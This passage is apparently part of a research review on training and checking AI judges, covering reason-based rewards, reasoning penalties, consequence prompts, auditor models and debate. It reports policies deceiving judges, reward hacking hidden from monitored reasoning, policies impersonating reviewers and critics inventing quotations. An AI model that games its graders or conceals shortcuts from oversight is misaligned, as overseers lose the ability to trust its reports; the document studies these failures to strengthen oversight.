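where H is the number of human points, P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human point, and the sum covers only the positions k where the judge's reason matches. Suppose that the experts made four points and the judge lists three reasons, of which the first and third match. The reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the two matching reasons come first, it rises to (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50.

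This reward produced more accurate judges than rewarding the verdict alone. On JudgeBench, a test with difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

Training that rewarded only the verdict made the reasons worse. Of the points made by humans, the share that the larger judge also made fell from 25% to 21%, but it rose to 37% when training rewarded the reasons too. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero under the combined reward.

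The researchers also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons, and it then gave verdicts that contradicted them. A developer who grades a judge's reasons therefore can't assume that its verdict will follow from them.

### Do better reasons produce better policies?

Wang, Liu and colleagues used two of their judges to train policies. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the policy trained on the judge with the combined reward scored 69.1%, and the one trained on the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. But a language model scores Arena-Hard, and policies trained against gpt-oss-like judges had earned high scores there by deception.

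*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence because some of its tests have answer keys. It first compares two existing judges that were almost equally accurate on human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%). RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 40%. When each judge was used to train a policy, both policies' rewards rose steadily, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

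They then trained their own judges with one of two rewards. The first required only a correct verdict. The second also required the judge's reasons to agree, according to gpt-oss-120b, with a reference explanation that Gemini 3 Pro had written or compiled from human reviews. The table compares these judges with untrained ones. The four tests with answer keys cover maths, science and programming.

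| Judge used to train the policy | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | Policy's average, four tests with answer keys | Policy's average, all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 45.8% | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 44.6% | 59.5 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 40.0% | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 46.9% | 61.9 | 59.4 |
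| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 63.4 | 61.7 |

The policy averaged 64.2 on the four tests with answer keys before this training, so training with any of the judges made it somewhat worse at them. Judges rewarded for both verdicts and reasons lowered these scores less than judges rewarded for verdicts alone, but hardly less than untrained judges. Their lead over the untrained judges comes mostly from tests of general conversation that language models score. Rewarding sound reasons therefore seems to prevent some harm, but it is less clear that it makes policies better.

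Lai and colleagues also argue that sound reasons predict a judge's usefulness far better than accuracy does. Across their judges, the policies' average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of cases in which the judge gave both the right verdict and sound reasons, but only 0.37 with accuracy. That contrast seems to depend heavily on RRM-32B, for which accuracy would have been a very poor guide. Among the other six judges, which are the ones in the table, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81, so accuracy would have been a reasonable guide to them.

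The measure of soundness also has a weakness, because a judge could score well by reasoning like Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini supplied the reference explanations and decided whether other judges' reasons agreed with them. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b, the model that graded reasons during training, gave unsound reasons for 38% of its own correct verdicts.

Neither experiment checked whether the reasons the judges gave were the ones that determined their verdicts. A judge could learn to list the points that human experts usually make while still preferring the longer response. Repeating the test from *The Silent Judge* on these judges would help check this. If rewarding reasons makes a judge more faithful, false dates and authors should either influence it less or appear more often in its rationales.

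### Grading the reasoning can hide the problem

Google accidentally tested what can happen when training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. In a small run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The model was a policy, not a judge, and the run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

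Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the policy took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

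The same could happen to a judge. Suppose a developer penalises every rationale that gives length as a reason. The judge can avoid the penalty by ignoring length, or by still preferring longer responses but citing their thoroughness instead. The second change may be easier to learn, and a reviewer who reads only the rationales would see the same improvement either way.

The rewards used by Wang, Liu and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues are safer in one respect, because they give credit for specific evidence rather than penalising an admission. They also require a correct verdict. But they still influence what the judge writes, so a developer needs a separate test of what affects its verdicts, such as adding a cue and checking whether the verdicts change.

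### Telling a judge that its verdict has consequences

People often judge more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify their decisions. The closest experiment on AI judges varied the consequences for the model being judged instead of whether the judge expected to justify itself. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three judges decide whether responses were safe, and sometimes added a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote the responses. In one version, low scores would lead to retraining, and in another, to permanent shutdown. In a third, high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

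The judges tended to become more lenient when their prompts mentioned consequences. The largest change was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. For one set of prompts, it labeled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses unsafe when the judge's prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when the judge's prompt mentioned deployment.

This was the largest of dozens of changes, most of which were much smaller. It came from prompts in HarmBench, where the three judges called 2 to 3 percentage points fewer responses unsafe on average. On WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, one judge became slightly stricter, one barely changed and one became about 1.6 points more lenient.

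More lenient judges aren't necessarily less accurate. On HarmBench, the judges also stopped flagging some safe responses. They seem to have changed how much evidence they needed before calling a response unsafe, much as intelligence analysts do when their bosses punish only one kind of mistake.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. The lack of matches is suspicious because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which would probably come up at least occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may not have processed the reasoning text properly. Even a working keyword search would miss reasoning that described the stakes in other words.

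These prompts don't reproduce the human experiments on accountability. The prompts threatened the model under evaluation, not the judge, and gave the judge no reason to expect that anyone would examine its reasoning.

### Having a second model read the reasons

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had a second model examine the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts or most people preferred a particular option. An auditor model from another company then read the question, Qwen's reasoning and its answer, and gave the final answer.

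Qwen was right 80.5% of the time without an auditor. Adding GPT-4o as an auditor raised this to 82.4%, and choosing the best auditor for each kind of cue raised it to 88.4%. But developers can choose this way only if they already know which kind of cue is present, and they usually won't when the output comes from a policy that is exploring new ways to exploit the judge.

Auditors that were hard to mislead on their own did not always correct Qwen. When Kimi-K2.5 saw the questions with a false majority opinion but without Qwen's reasoning, it answered 87.5% correctly. As an auditor, it was right only 40.0% of the time. Qwen's argument seems to have swayed it, just as a candidate's reasoning can sway a judge.

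Even when an audit succeeds, the written reasons may contribute little. GLM-5 was the most accurate auditor when the user stated a preference for a wrong answer, at 89.0%, but it scored 88.5% on the same kind of question when it worked alone. The benefit probably came from asking a better model, with almost none from reading Qwen's reasoning.

### Giving the policy an opponent

In debate training, the policy also acts as a critic that attacks its own solutions before the judge gives a verdict. This resembles the self-criticism Tetlock found in people who expected to face an unfamiliar audience, except that the criticism comes from a model other than the judge.

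In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The solver received r, the share of votes in favour, and the critic received 1 − r, apart from any penalties for format or length.

With a critic, the policy's peak accuracy closed

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. That is only about two percentage points. Preventing the later decline may matter more, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

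Without a critic, the policy learned to write comments that looked as if the judge or a reviewer had written them. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A policy can therefore affect how carefully a judge reasons, as well as what it concludes. With a critic, the policy didn't learn this impersonation, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step.

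Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Policies then fooled it sooner. Because the judge was otherwise the same model, this is useful evidence that reasoning protects a judge during training, though it comes from maths, where a judge that reasons can check the work. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the lost reasoning, bringing accuracy close to what the ordinary judge achieved with a single critique.

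The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the solution. In a summary of the work, the researchers compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and acknowledge that theirs fell short, partly because it relied on bold type and capital letters.

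In another test, the critic earned rewards for convincing the judge of the truth. It learned to do this only slowly, although a version trained to classify solutions became good at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. A critic can be able to detect a wrong answer and still fail to persuade the judge, which limits how much debate can help.

### Which conditions do these methods meet?

The table applies five of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability to the AI methods. The judge's audience here is whoever checks or challenges it. The table omits the condition that the audience has a legitimate reason for asking, because that condition concerns people's resentment of unfair controls and none of these experiments tested anything similar.

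| Method | Applies before the verdict | Audience's views unknown | Audience well informed | Audience wants accuracy | Audience examines the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for verdicts only | Yes | No | Yes, if the labels are right | Yes | No |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt about consequences | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Audit by a second model | No | Yes | Depends on the auditor | Yes | Yes |
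| Debate | Yes | No | Yes | No, it wants to win | No, it attacks the answer |

Rewarding both verdicts and reasons meets the most conditions, but it fails the condition that the judge not know the grader's views. A judge that receives thousands of rewards from the same grader can learn what that grader rewards and adopt its mistakes. Changing graders during training might reduce this, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

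In the second-model audit, the auditor's views are unknown to the first judge only because that judge isn't told an audit will happen. So the audit can correct a verdict but can't make the first judge more careful. None of these experiments told a judge, before it saw the outputs, that a well-informed reviewer with unknown views would examine its reasoning. This would be easy to test by adding one sentence to the judge's prompt, with an equally long but irrelevant sentence as the control.
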